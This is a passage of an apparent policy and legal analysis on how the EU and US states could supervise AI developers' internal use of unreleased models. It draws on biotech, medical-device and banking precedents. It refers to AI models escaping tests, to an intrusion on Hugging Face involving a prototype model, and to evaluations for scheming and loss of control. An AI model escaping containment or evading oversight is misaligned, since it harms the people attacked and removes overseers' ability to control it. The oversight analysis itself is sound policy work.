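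In both California and New York, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to file a document or report an incident, makes a materially false statement or breaks its own framework. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act, as Morrison Foerster reports. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would probably worry more about bad publicity than about a $1 million fine, which is 0.005% of that revenue.

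California does not inspect developers, so it relies partly on employees to report dangers. A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents for warning the attorney general or a federal authority of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern. An engineer who only uses the model at work does not get this protection, although California's general whistleblower law still applies. New York dropped the whistleblower protections and third-party audits that earlier drafts of its law had included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

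New York has two other advantages, the first of which is registration. Under the codified rule (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026), a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which publishes a list of the developers and charges them for its costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office learns who owns the company and whom to contact, but not which models it has, so Kwon and Casper are right that registration solves only half of the problem. That half is the more basic one, though, because an authority has to know a developer exists before questioning it.

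New York's office can also make rules. It may consider additional reporting requirements if they help safety and transparency, and the act gives information after critical incidents as an example. If the quarterly summaries are uninformative, the office could try to require more without a new law. A developer would probably challenge a rule that demanded raw test results, because the legislators chose to require summaries.

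### Illinois's audit

Illinois's SB 315 has most of the same provisions. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law requires large developers to address risks from internal use in their frameworks, file disclosure statements and pay fees, and it protects employees who report violations. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) states that summaries on internal use go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Incident reports go to the same agency and to the attorney general within 72 hours.

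Under a new requirement, from 1 January 2028 a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section on frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor reports on whether the developer complied and makes recommendations. Because the framework covers internal use, an outsider will for the first time have a legal task that includes checking what the developer does with its models in-house. LegiScan's summary of the bill also mentions rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results.

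The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own framework. The auditor should find out if a developer promises to monitor every internal agent but monitors only half of them, but has little to test if the developer promises only "appropriate" monitoring. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Companies do the same in financial auditing, where decades of accounting standards and professional liability limit the damage from that arrangement.

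AI auditing has no comparable standards yet. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in a newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers*, that the Illinois law depends on a profession that does not exist. They may be too pessimistic, since the law leaves eighteen months between signature and the first audits, and California is trying to create such a profession. According to a California State Senate press release, SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations with requirements for expertise from 1 January 2027. Developers can choose whether to use them. The column reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law. Their support suggests that they do not expect the audits to be very burdensome.

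### The federal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is far more than any of the three states can ask for. Evaluations under the bill would look for scheming and loss of control, among other things. However, the bill covers internal use less clearly than the state laws do. It applies to anyone who develops an advanced AI system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and Kwon and Casper think this arguably covers a system that a company trains to automate its own research.

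The bill's weakness is enforcement. It forbids developers from deploying a system unless they have complied, but "deploy" means giving access to it outside the developer's custody. A company that only uses the system internally can therefore ignore the prohibition. It would still breach its duty to take part in the evaluations, but the department would first have to know that the system existed. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run such a system for years unless an employee spoke up or the company released it.

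| Law | Trigger | Duty for internal use | Receiving body | Power to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million for most duties | Framework, quarterly summaries, incident reports within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Review of reports; the attorney general can sue |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, with a link to New York | The same, but incidents within 72 hours, and registration | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Can add reporting duties by rule; the attorney general can sue |
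| Illinois, SB 315 | Modelled on the other two | Framework, periodic summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, registration | Emergency Management Agency; also the attorney general for incidents | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| Federal bill | Developing advanced AI for use in commerce | Provide code, data and weights on request | Department of Energy | Full technical access, but the sanction depends on release |

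### Confidentiality in the state laws

California exempts the summaries and incident reports from its public records law and limits access to staff with a specific need to know. New York has similar rules. These rules address developers' common objection that reports on internal models could leak. The public will get only anonymised, aggregated reports, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. When developers redact their published documents, for instance to protect trade secrets, they must explain the redactions as far as possible and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

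New York's office may pass incident reports and summaries on internal use to "other governmental entities". The legislators probably had American agencies in mind, but the wording does not exclude foreign ones. The AI Office might therefore learn about a developer's internal model from New York even if it could not have asked the developer for the information. New York's office does not have to share anything, and it may consider trade secrets and national security when deciding.

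### Genetically modified micro-organisms

The closest precedent in EU law is Directive 2009/41/EC, which regulates the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, such as a bacterium that a company alters to produce an enzyme. Contained use includes modifying, growing, storing, transporting and destroying the organism under measures that limit its contact with people and the environment. The directive covers a company from its first experiment, even if it never sells the bacterium, and has no general exemption for research.

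A separate law, Directive 2001/18/EC, applies when a company deliberately releases a genetically modified organism into the environment, for example in a field trial, or places it on the market. It defines placing on the market as making the organism available to third parties, but excludes supplying micro-organisms for contained use. One laboratory can give a strain to another without placing it on the market, because the first directive already regulates what both do with it. Legislators could define market placement narrowly because another law covered laboratory use. The AI Act has no such second law, which is one reason the Commission and its critics argue so much about its definition of market placement.

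The duties under the contained-use directive increase with risk. The user, meaning whoever is responsible for the work, assesses the risk and assigns the activity to one of four classes:

| Class | Risk | Before the work starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Notify the authority when using the premises for the first time |
| 2 | Low | Notify the activity; at new premises, normally wait 45 days |
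| 3 and 4 | Moderate and high | Obtain written consent, which takes up to 45 days at suitable premises already notified for such work and up to 90 days otherwise |

After the first notification of the premises, a laboratory can carry out any number of class 1 experiments without asking anyone, provided it keeps records. Only the minority of experiments that are dangerous have to wait. This partly answers the worry that supervision would slow research by requiring approval for thousands of harmless runs.

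As under the EU's Code of Practice for AI, the user makes the initial risk assessment. But if there is doubt about the class, the stricter measures apply unless the authority agrees that the evidence justifies weaker ones. The user must also tell the authority about changes that could significantly affect the risk, and the authority can then change the conditions, suspend the work or end it. The user must inform the authority immediately after an accident, defined as a significant and unintended release that could present a hazard, so the duty applies even if nobody has fallen ill. An AI law with this definition would clearly have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

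The directive requires national authorities to organise inspections but leaves the details to the member states, so it is a better model for the principle of inspection than for an inspector's exact powers. It allows less secrecy than the American AI laws. A company can ask the authority to protect sensitive information, but some items in its notification can never be secret, including the location, the general characteristics of the organism, the class, the containment measures and the evaluation of foreseeable harm. An equivalent rule for AI would let the public know that a developer was running a high-risk model in Dublin, and how it isolated the model, without revealing how the model worked.

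The analogy fails in three places. Biologists can estimate the hazard of a modified bacterium partly from what they know about the parent organism and the inserted gene, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. There is also no accepted list that assigns models to classes. If a supervisor required the strict class whenever there was doubt, nearly every case involving the most capable models would fall into it.

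Containment is also harder to apply to a coding agent, which is useful because it can reach the company's code and servers, than to a pathogen, which a microbiologist can study inside a sealed cabinet. The directive therefore fits tests in an isolated environment better than ordinary internal use. Biological work also stays much the same throughout a project, while a developer may give an agent new tools every week. If each new permission needed a decision that took 45 days, the developer would have to break the rule or abandon the tool.

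### Devices that hospitals make for themselves

The Medical Devices Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, belongs to the same family of product law as the AI Act. Under Article 5(4), a device that a hospital makes and uses internally counts as put into service. The articles of the AI Act treat own use the same way for systems but not for general-purpose models. Like the deforestation regulation, the hospital rule helps both sides. It is further evidence that EU legislators can cover own use explicitly when they want to, but also that regulating in-house use is quite normal in product law, though a developer's lawyer might call it a strange extension.

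Article 5(5) exempts hospitals from most of the Regulation if they meet several conditions, though the relevant general safety and performance requirements still apply. The hospital must not transfer the device to another legal entity. It must work under a quality management system, document the design and manufacture, review experience from clinical use and correct faults. It must justify in its documentation why no equivalent device on the market can meet the specific needs of its patients at the appropriate level of performance. It must also publish a declaration that identifies the device and give the authority information on request. Member states can inspect the hospital's activities and restrict particular types of device. The exemption does not cover industrial-scale manufacture.

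Suppose a hospital in Ghent prints a surgical guide for an unusual jaw operation. It does not need a certificate, but its declaration is public, and an inspector can ask why it did not buy a guide. The exemption ends if the hospital starts supplying a clinic that is a separate company, even if both belong to the same group. If the same condition applied to AI, the Californian parent's model would no longer be in purely internal use once its Dublin subsidiary had access.

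The reasons for exempting hospitals do not apply to AI developers, although lighter duties in exchange for openness is an attractive bargain. Hospitals get the exemption because they make small numbers of devices for patients whose needs the market does not meet, and doctors who know those patients supervise the use. An in-house device is usually a modest variation on known products, whereas a developer's internal model may be more dangerous than anything it sells. The condition that the market offers no equivalent product would also have a perverse effect. A developer could always meet it by pointing out that its unreleased model outperforms every model on the market, so more capable models would get the exemption more easily. The exclusion of industrial-scale use would transfer better, since a company that runs thousands of agents day and night could hardly claim to be operating on a small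 scale.

### Banks' risk models

Banks must hold capital against the risk that borrowers fail to repay. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, Regulation (EU) No 575/2013, lets a bank calculate part of this capital requirement with its own statistical models instead of the standard formulas, but Article 143 requires the bank to get permission first. The European Central Bank (ECB) grants this permission to the largest banks in the euro area. The permission requirement does not depend on market placement, since the bank does not sell these models.

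A bank needs permission only to rely on its model to satisfy a legal requirement. It does not need permission for internal use as such, and Article 145 in fact requires a bank to have used broadly suitable rating systems for its own risk management for at least three years before it qualifies for that permission. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer that uses an unreleased model to evaluate a new product and offers the results as evidence that the product is safe. A supervisor could then ask for proof that the evaluating model works. The banking rules offer much less support for requiring permission before engineers use a model to write code.

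Banking supervision handles the problem of small changes better than either the American state laws or the Code of Practice. A bank needs new permission for a material change to an approved model and must notify the supervisor of all other changes. Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014 limited the bank's discretion over what counts as material by setting qualitative criteria and numerical thresholds, including a fall of 1.5% or more in the bank's total risk-weighted credit exposures, the figure that determines how much capital it needs. AI has no single output of this kind, but a supervisor could at least specify in advance some changes that a developer must treat as material, such as giving a model internet access or permission to start training runs.

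Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013, which gave the ECB its supervisory tasks, allows it to demand documents, question staff and inspect a bank's premises, without warning if the inspection requires it. In some countries the ECB needs a court's approval before it inspects. The AI Office has no right of entry in a case about a general-purpose model. The ECB's inspections are evidence that outsiders can examine commercially valuable models in detail. Supervisors' staff have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave, and they can normally disclose confidential information only in a summary or aggregate form that does not identify a bank.

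Three differences limit how far the banking precedent applies to AI. First, a bank applies for permission because using its own model may lower its capital requirement, and it can return to the standard formulas if the ECB refuses. An AI developer gains nothing by applying and has no standard formula to fall back on. Second, supervisors can compare a bank's predictions with later loan defaults, but there is no long record of AI escapes against which to test a developer's estimate. Third, an AI model is more valuable to a thief than most credit models are, so the precedent supports inspection on the developer's premises more than the transfer of weights to the supervisor.

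### The triggers compared

Suppose a developer that already has large revenues plans to train a model with 2.0 × 10^26 operations, enough to exceed the American thresholds. It allocates the computing power on 15 December 2026, starts training on 11 January 2027, lets staff use the model from 12 April and releases it on 1 July. The table shows when supervision would begin under each trigger if the law applied that trigger to AI models.

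| Trigger | Example | When supervision would begin |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of the developer | RAISE Act | Before training starts on 11 January |
| Consent for high-risk work | Contained-use directive | With the application on 15 December; work could start by 15 March if the authority took 90 days and agreed |
| Start of training | SB 53 | 11 January |
| First use by staff | Hospital rule | 12 April |
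| Release | AI Act, on a literal reading | 1 July |
| Reliance for a legal purpose | Bank models | When the developer applies to use the model as evidence, if ever |

Consent is the only one of these triggers that could prevent an accident, but it is also the most burdensome. If the law treated training as high-risk work, the developer would lose up to nine weeks, from 11 January to 15 March. If only internal use needed consent, an application in December would cause no delay, but the authority would have to decide before the model existed and its capabilities could be measured.

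First use by staff matches the risk more closely than release does, but its date is hard to establish if staff use snapshots of an unfinished model, as they did with Claude Opus 4.6. The start of a large training run is easier to establish, because the company needs contracts, chips and electricity for it. Under California's law, when the Department of Technology recommends new definitions each year, it is also to consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer is covered. But a training trigger applies equally to a model with no tools and one that runs much of the company, so the law still needs a second test for how the developer uses the model.

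The triggers also differ in how far they reach abroad. The RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in New York, so a model used by engineers in Manhattan would very probably qualify even if it ran on servers elsewhere. The EU regimes for laboratories and hospitals depend on work or premises in the Union, and the ECB supervises banks in participating member states. If a developer had engineers in Dublin, a trigger based on use would let the AI Office supervise their use of its models. If all the developer's staff and servers were in California, none of the three EU precedents would support supervising it, because its laboratory would be outside the Union.

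## Which mandates would have to be widened, and by what instrument

Only the Commission's mandate over general-purpose models would have to be widened substantially for the Union to supervise internal use with confidence. That mandate depends on definitions in the AI Act, so the Commission cannot widen it alone. The AI Office's units need clearer tasks more than new powers, and most other authorities could help just by passing on what they learn.

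| Body | What is missing | Text to change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission as enforcer | Clear authority over models used only in-house, a quick way to suspend their use, and a right of entry | Articles 2, 3, 55 and 93 of the AI Act, plus a new article on inspections | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal |
| AI Safety unit | An explicit task to follow internal use | Mission statement | Commission |
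| Regulation and Compliance unit | A settled position on which internal uses trigger duties | Mission statement and guidelines | Commission |
| Scientific panel | A secure claim to information about unreleased models | Article 91 | Parliament and Council |
| National market surveillance authorities | In 16 member states, a finally appointed authority | National law | Each member state |
| Data protection authorities | A say over risks unrelated to personal data | None advisable | – |
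| Cybersecurity authorities under NIS2 | Coverage of AI developers as such, and of attacks by their models | The NIS2 directive, then national law | Parliament and Council, then each member state |

### The bodies one by one

Giving the Commission new powers would achieve little on its own, because a developer could still object that it is not the "provider" of its internal model. The legislators would have to change who counts as a provider before a power of urgent suspension or a right of entry would be of much use.

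The Commission could write new mission statements for the two units without asking anyone. It could tell the AI Safety unit to keep an overview of unreleased models, and the Regulation and Compliance unit to prepare the legal case for acting on them. The Office already follows the subject to some extent. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), in November it gave the Act's Advisory Forum an overview of technological developments that included the automation of AI research. New mission statements would mainly protect this work if priorities changed.

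The scientific panel can already warn the AI Office about a model that is not on sale, but only if it knows the model exists. The smallest useful change would be to amend Article 91, which lets the Commission request information from a provider on the panel's behalf. The article could state that such a request may cover any general-purpose model the provider develops or uses.

National market surveillance authorities are a poor choice for new powers. The AI Omnibus moved enforcement for certain general-purpose AI systems to the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, and giving national authorities a role over the models inside these systems would split enforcement that legislators have just combined. Many of these authorities are also barely in place. In November 2026, more than a year after the August 2025 deadline, the Commission confirmed that six countries had not chosen an authority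 to enforce the Act and that ten had made only a provisional choice, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am. Hungary, which has made the most ambitious proposal for supervising developers, is one of the six.

Data protection authorities have powers that the AI Office lacks in cases about models. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they can enter a company's premises and ban it from processing personal data, temporarily or for good. If a developer in Dublin let an unreleased model read its customers' messages to look for fraud, the Irish authority could stop that use without asking whether the model was on the market. It could not use the same power against a coding agent just because the agent might escape. Almost any internal agent handles some personal data, if only engineers' names, so an authority might be tempted to use the GDPR against such an agent anyway, but a court would probably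 object that its aim was unrelated to data protection.

NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, sets cybersecurity duties for companies in listed sectors such as cloud computing and data centres. A covered company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Developing AI models is not a listed sector, though some AI developers may be covered because of other services they sell. The directive deals mainly with the security of a company's own systems and services, so after an intrusion like the one in July, Hugging Face would be the more obvious company to file a report, if the directive covered it.

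The legislators could add developers of models with systemic risk to the list of entities NIS2 covers and require them to report attacks by their own models. This would cover attacks by models that escape from tests, since NIS2 has no exemption for AI research, but not a dangerous model that has not yet attacked anyone. The change would also be slow to take effect, because member states must write a directive into national law. In November 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of them for missing the deadline to do this for NIS2.

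### The instruments from weakest to strongest

| Instrument | Who decides | What it could do for internal use | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Commission | Assign the subject to a unit | Oblige a company to do anything |
| Guidelines | Commission | Explain which internal uses the Commission treats as market placement | Bind a court or create a new trigger |
| Revised Code of Practice | The AI Office organises the drafting; each developer decides whether to sign | Require a report before staff start using a model | Bind non-signatories or extend the Act's scope |
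| Implementing act | Commission, with a committee of member states | Set out how evaluations work in practice | Add a power that the Act does not contain |
| Delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Add internal use to the required documentation | Change whom the Act covers |
| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and Council | Create a trigger and new powers | Exceed the Union's competence |
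| Separate law | Parliament and Council | Regulate the development of AI from the first large training run | Escape the same Treaty limits |

New guidelines would help because lawyers still describe the present rule differently. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, advises that the Act generally does not apply to a model used only internally if the *model* is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. Recital 97 applies both conditions to the *process* instead. If engineers write product code with an unreleased model that they could easily replace, the company therefore has duties under the recital's wording but not under Weil's. The Commission could settle its own position in a few sentences. It could also say whether training a successor is an essential process, and when provisional use by staff becomes first use.

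The guidelines could also set out when a developer must report an incident that begins in a test. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Guidelines could not settle the point, because they do not bind the courts.

A revised Code could bring the Model Report forward to the day staff start using a model for their work. In the earlier example of a model released on 1 July 2027, the AI Office would receive the report on 12 April. Some developers might accept this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in a late November 2026 essay for independent outside experts to take part in development and testing, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). But developers can refuse to sign, and those that most need supervision may be the most likely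 to refuse.

Under Article 53(6), the Commission can adopt delegated acts to amend the annexes that list what a model's technical documentation must contain, in light of technological developments. It could require every provider to describe how it has used the model in-house and which unreleased models helped to build it. Signatories of the Code already report much of this, but a delegated act would bind other providers too. It would still apply only to models within the Act, because EU law allows delegated acts to change only a law's non-essential elements, and the question of who has duties is clearly essential.

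An amendment need not take long. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June (Mondaq, *The AI Digital Omnibus*). It entered into force little more than eight months after the proposal. That speed may be hard to repeat, because the Omnibus mostly gave companies more time and less work. It also did not suspend or postpone the existing duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. A separate law on AI development would probably take as long as the AI Act itself, which took legislators more than three years.

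### Amendments that would close most of the gap

The legislators could extend the Act to internal use, defined as a developer's use of its own general-purpose model for any purpose other than training, testing or evaluating that model. They would have to add internal use to both Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope, and the definition of "provider" in Article 3(3). If they changed only Article 2(1)(a), the Act would apply to internal use but the Commission would still have no provider to question.

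The trigger should cover only models with systemic risk, and should activate only the duties to notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and protect the model. Writing instructions for customers serves little purpose when a developer has none. It would therefore be a mistake to define internal use as market placement, which would impose every duty for models, including those that serve customers and rights holders.

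This amendment would cover the model that staff use only for memos, which escapes the Act under both the literal reading and the integration argument. Combined with a duty to notify, it would also ease a problem that Kwon and Casper call circular: oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. It would do so because the developer would have to tell the Commission about the model without being asked.

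A trigger based on use in the Union would miss a model that only staff in California use. The legislators could add a second trigger, under which a company that sells one systemic-risk model in the Union would have the same duties for any other systemic-risk model it uses, anywhere in the world. That would cover OpenAI and Anthropic as they operate today, but not a laboratory that sells nothing in the Union.

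The legislators could narrow the research exception in Article 3(63) to models that are themselves the object of research or development. A model in training would stay outside the Act until staff gave it other tasks, while a model that tuned another model's training would be covered. Pistillo reaches a similar result by reading the Act's scope and research provisions together. An amendment would make this result explicit, so the Commission would no longer have to rely on a recital.

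The exception would still cover a model that escapes from a test before any employee has used it. A further sentence could therefore provide that no research exemption releases a developer from the duty to contain a systemic-risk model or to report a serious incident outside the test environment. This is the least burdensome of the changes, and the one that the events of July most directly support. It would not affect experiments inside a sound test environment.

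A new point in Article 93(1) could let the Commission order a developer to suspend its own use of a model for up to 30 days if the model posed a serious and urgent risk at Union level. The Commission would need evidence of the risk but not a completed evaluation, and could extend the order only after carrying out an evaluation. The developer should remain free to examine the model in isolation so that it can find and repair the fault.

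A power to suspend internal use would probably have changed little in July 2026. OpenAI voluntarily stopped using its prototype within days of discovering the prototype's role, and before then nobody outside the company knew there was anything to suspend. The power would matter if a developer kept using a model after an escape because a competitor was close behind.

**On-site inspection.** The AI Office can already inspect premises in cases about certain AI systems, and the legislators could extend that power to models. Inspectors could then compare a developer's answers with its logs and question engineers who had seen an alert. They would have to stay within the subject of the inspection. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court of Justice annulled two competition inspections because the Commission had told its inspectors beforehand about a separate suspicion, and they had found documents about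 it while searching for something else. Inspectors could visit only premises in the Union, so the power would be of little use if a company had an office in Dublin but kept its logs and engineers in California.

| Case | Present law | Change that would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin staff use an unreleased model only for memos | Probably no duties | Trigger for internal use |
| Dublin staff use it to train a successor | Disputed | Trigger, with the narrower research exception |
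| A model under test escapes before staff have used it | Disputed | Duty to contain and report |
| A developer keeps using a model after an escape | Mitigation, but only after an evaluation | Power to suspend |
| A developer's answers omit an internal alert | A fine, if the Office finds out | Inspection |
| Only Californian staff use the model, and the company sells another in the EU | Very probably no duties | Trigger with the link to sales |
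| The same, but the company sells nothing in the EU | Very probably no duties | None of these |

### Whether the internal market is a sufficient basis

The legislators based the AI Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets them harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. A developer could challenge the amendments by arguing that a model which never reaches a market has nothing to do with the internal market.

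Its best precedent is *Germany v Parliament and Council* (C-376/98), the *Tobacco Advertising* case of 2000. The Court annulled a directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising. It held that the Treaty gives the Union no general power to regulate the internal market. A measure must genuinely aim to improve how the market works, and an abstract risk of obstacles to trade is not enough. The Court accepted that the Union could ban tobacco advertisements in magazines, because magazines cross borders and diverging national bans would probably have hindered their sale. But banning them on ashtrays and parasols in cafés did nothing to help trade in those articles. A model that stays in its developer's data centre is closer to the ashtrays and parasols, because it does not cross borders as magazines do.

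The Commission could reply with *British American Tobacco* (C-491/01), decided two years later. The Court upheld tar limits even for cigarettes that manufacturers in the Union made solely for export, because some might return illegally and undermine the rules for the market. An internal model could likewise affect the market if a thief stole and sold it, or if it passed a hidden fault to a successor that customers use. Not every situation under such a law needs its own link to trade. In *Österreichischer Rundfunk* (2003), the Court applied the Union's old data protection directive, which had the same Treaty basis, to the way Austrian public bodies reported salaries to the national audit office.

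Existing laws support the Commission too. The AI Act already covers systems that a provider puts into service for its own use, and the regulation on banks' internal risk models also rests on Article 114. The developer would point to the two directives on genetically modified organisms. The one on releasing and marketing the organisms rests on the Union's internal market powers, but the one on contained use in laboratories rests on its environmental powers. The legislators evidently saw work inside a laboratory as a different subject. It is hard to see how most rules on AI could rest on environmental powers.

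The argument about circumvention is strong when a company uses one model internally and sells another in the Union, because the internal model can affect the one on the market, but it is weak for a laboratory with no products. A separate law covering every large training run would therefore be easier to challenge than the amendments, especially if it applied regardless of sales. Supporters of such a law could rely on Article 352 of the Treaty, which lets the Union act where no other article gives it the power, but the Council would have to agree unanimously, so one government could block it. The argument from market fragmentation would strengthen if member states began passing their own laws on internal use, as three American states have.

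### Rights, secrets and national security

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research in Article 13 and the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16. Article 52 allows the legislators to limit either right by law if they respect its essence and the limit is proportionate, and in *Sky Österreich* (2013) the Court held that public authorities may restrict business freedom in a broad range of ways. A duty to assess a model's risks and report its escapes leaves researchers free to choose their questions and run their experiments. A suspension is much more restrictive, which is why it has a 30-day limit and an exception for examining the model. None of the amendments would require the Commission to approve experiments in advance, a requirement that would be much harder to reconcile with Article 13.

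To be proportionate, a measure must also be necessary. A developer could argue that the Union doesn't need a new power to suspend, because Commissioner Virkkunen says that the EU already has sufficient tools for AI systems that get out of control, as Arab 48 reports. The legislators could answer that no court has yet confirmed the Commission's reading of those tools. On complex technical questions the Court normally annuls a measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate, so the developer would probably lose this argument if the rules covered only the most capable models. It would have a better chance against rules that covered every company that builds an AI tool for its staff.

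Trade secret protection affects how a supervisor handles information, but hardly affects its right to obtain it. The EU's trade secrets directive, Directive (EU) 2016/943, does not affect laws that require companies to disclose information to authorities in the public interest, and Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the authorities to keep such information confidential. A developer could reasonably insist that inspectors read its training code on its own premises, but it could not refuse to show them the code.

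The national-security exclusion could create a larger gap. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national-security purposes. A developer that runs an agent for a defence ministry could keep that agent outside the Act, but not a coding agent that its product teams run on the same model. The provision refers to systems, not models, so the amendments should specify how the Act applies to a model that serves both uses. The simplest rule would exclude the defence use and keep the duties for all other uses. A supervisor would still struggle to check which uses were excluded, because the developer could say that the evidence was classified.

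### What governments, MEPs and researchers proposed in 2026

Hungary's informal paper of October 2026 went furthest, proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would be involved while developers build and test their most advanced systems. According to 444, the team could assess risks, intervene, and even slow or stop the development of models it considered dangerous. The paper also called for security-vetted evaluators and a network of national contact points in case a provider loses control of a model, as Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports. The Hungarian minister for science and technology, Zoltán Tanács, argued that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough and that governments must take over these initiatives.

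The Commission could set up such a team within the AI Office on its own, and developers could admit it voluntarily. Letting the team stop development would require an amendment. The team's legal form would also matter, because since *Meroni* (1958) the Court has limited how far EU institutions may hand discretionary powers to other bodies. In 2014 it allowed the EU's financial markets authority to restrict short selling, but only because the law defined that power precisely. An independent panel of experts with a broad right to stop research would be open to legal challenge under this case law. It would be safer for the experts to recommend a stop and the Commission to order it.

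Other proposals would leave the Commission's mandate as it is. Finland and Estonia asked for EU measures to respond to serious AI incidents and for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society organisations, supported by two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell. They asked the Commission to use its existing powers in full, "from evaluations to market removal and fines" in Uuk's words, and to check what providers declare about their own models. This would improve supervision of models on sale, but market removal makes little sense as a last resort against a model that is used only internally and was never on the market.

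*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) considers access to developers necessary but not sufficient. Developers decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. The Commission could put this taxonomy into guidelines or the Code. It would suit internal use well, since giving staff an unfinished model is also such a choice.

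Some MEPs want liability rules instead. The Commission proposed AI liability rules in 2022 and later abandoned them. In an October debate, centre-left and Green members demanded a new law that would make developers pay for damage such as AI-driven hacking, while centre-right members opposed it, citing bureaucracy and the need for investment, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru, which relayed a Politico report. Such a law would not have to depend on market placement, because an unreleased model can harm a victim just as much. But it would apply only after damage had occurred, and the victim would first have to find out whose model caused it, which Hugging Face did not know when it disclosed the July intrusion.

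The Commission's opposition to new powers matters most because only the Commission can formally propose an amendment. Virkkunen considers the existing tools sufficient, and the Commission also has a tactical reason for restraint. If the Commission proposed a trigger for internal use while it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies could cite the proposal as an admission that the present Act has no such trigger. The Commission could describe the amendment as a clarification, but a court would not have to accept that description. Reopening the Act would also allow Parliament and the Council to weaken it.

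Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided by late September whether to regulate more, given the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Governments' priorities also differed at a ministerial meeting on 1 December. Hungary wanted the EU to initiate an international agreement, Poland stressed investment and an automated response to cyberthreats, and Germany said Europe had to catch up in developing advanced models (UA.News, *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). An international agreement is the only one of these ideas that could cover a laboratory with no staff, servers or customers in the Union. It would need the participation of the United States, whose president has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax".

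Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers and resources. The Commission may propose amendments earlier. If it waited for the evaluation and the legislators then worked as fast as they did on the Omnibus, a trigger for internal use could enter into force around April 2029. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about thirteen months earlier.

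## What a supervisor would need in staff, access and information

Kwon and Casper identify two practical problems the AI Office would face even with a legal trigger for internal use. It cannot ask about an internal model it does not know exists, and a periodic assessment soon goes out of date if the developer changes the model every week. A register would help with the first, and reports tied to events would help with the second. The Office would also need access and skilled staff to check what developers tell it.

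### A register of internal models

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register themselves but not their models. The AI Office would need a register with an entry for each model, giving the compute used to train it, the date staff first used it and a named contact who can answer questions. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is an obvious criterion for registration, because developers already have to count training compute. That threshold alone would miss a smaller model made very capable by distillation. A capability threshold could cover such a model, for example if the developer's own tests showed that it matched the company's best released model at hacking or AI research. Developers could delay registration by delaying the tests, so the rule should require testing before staff get access.

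Kwon and Casper mention another possible threshold, the total compute a developer has spent on *running* a model. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. If a model uses 100 billion parameters at a time, and the company's staff and agents process 50 billion tokens a day, it would perform 10^22 operations a day and reach a threshold of 10^24 after 100 days. This threshold is hard to game, but it doesn't track risk closely, because a model that translates memos all day would reach it long before one that spends an hour breaking into a server. It would work best as a secondary test to catch models that the training and capability thresholds miss.

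A developer may also use several versions of the same model internally. One team may fine-tune a copy for its own purpose, and another may remove the safeguards from a second copy. Registering every copy separately would soon make the register unmanageable, but registering only the original would leave the Office unaware of the most dangerous versions. A reasonable compromise is one entry per base model, listing the variants in use and how their safeguards differ.

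### Reports on use, and events that force a new assessment

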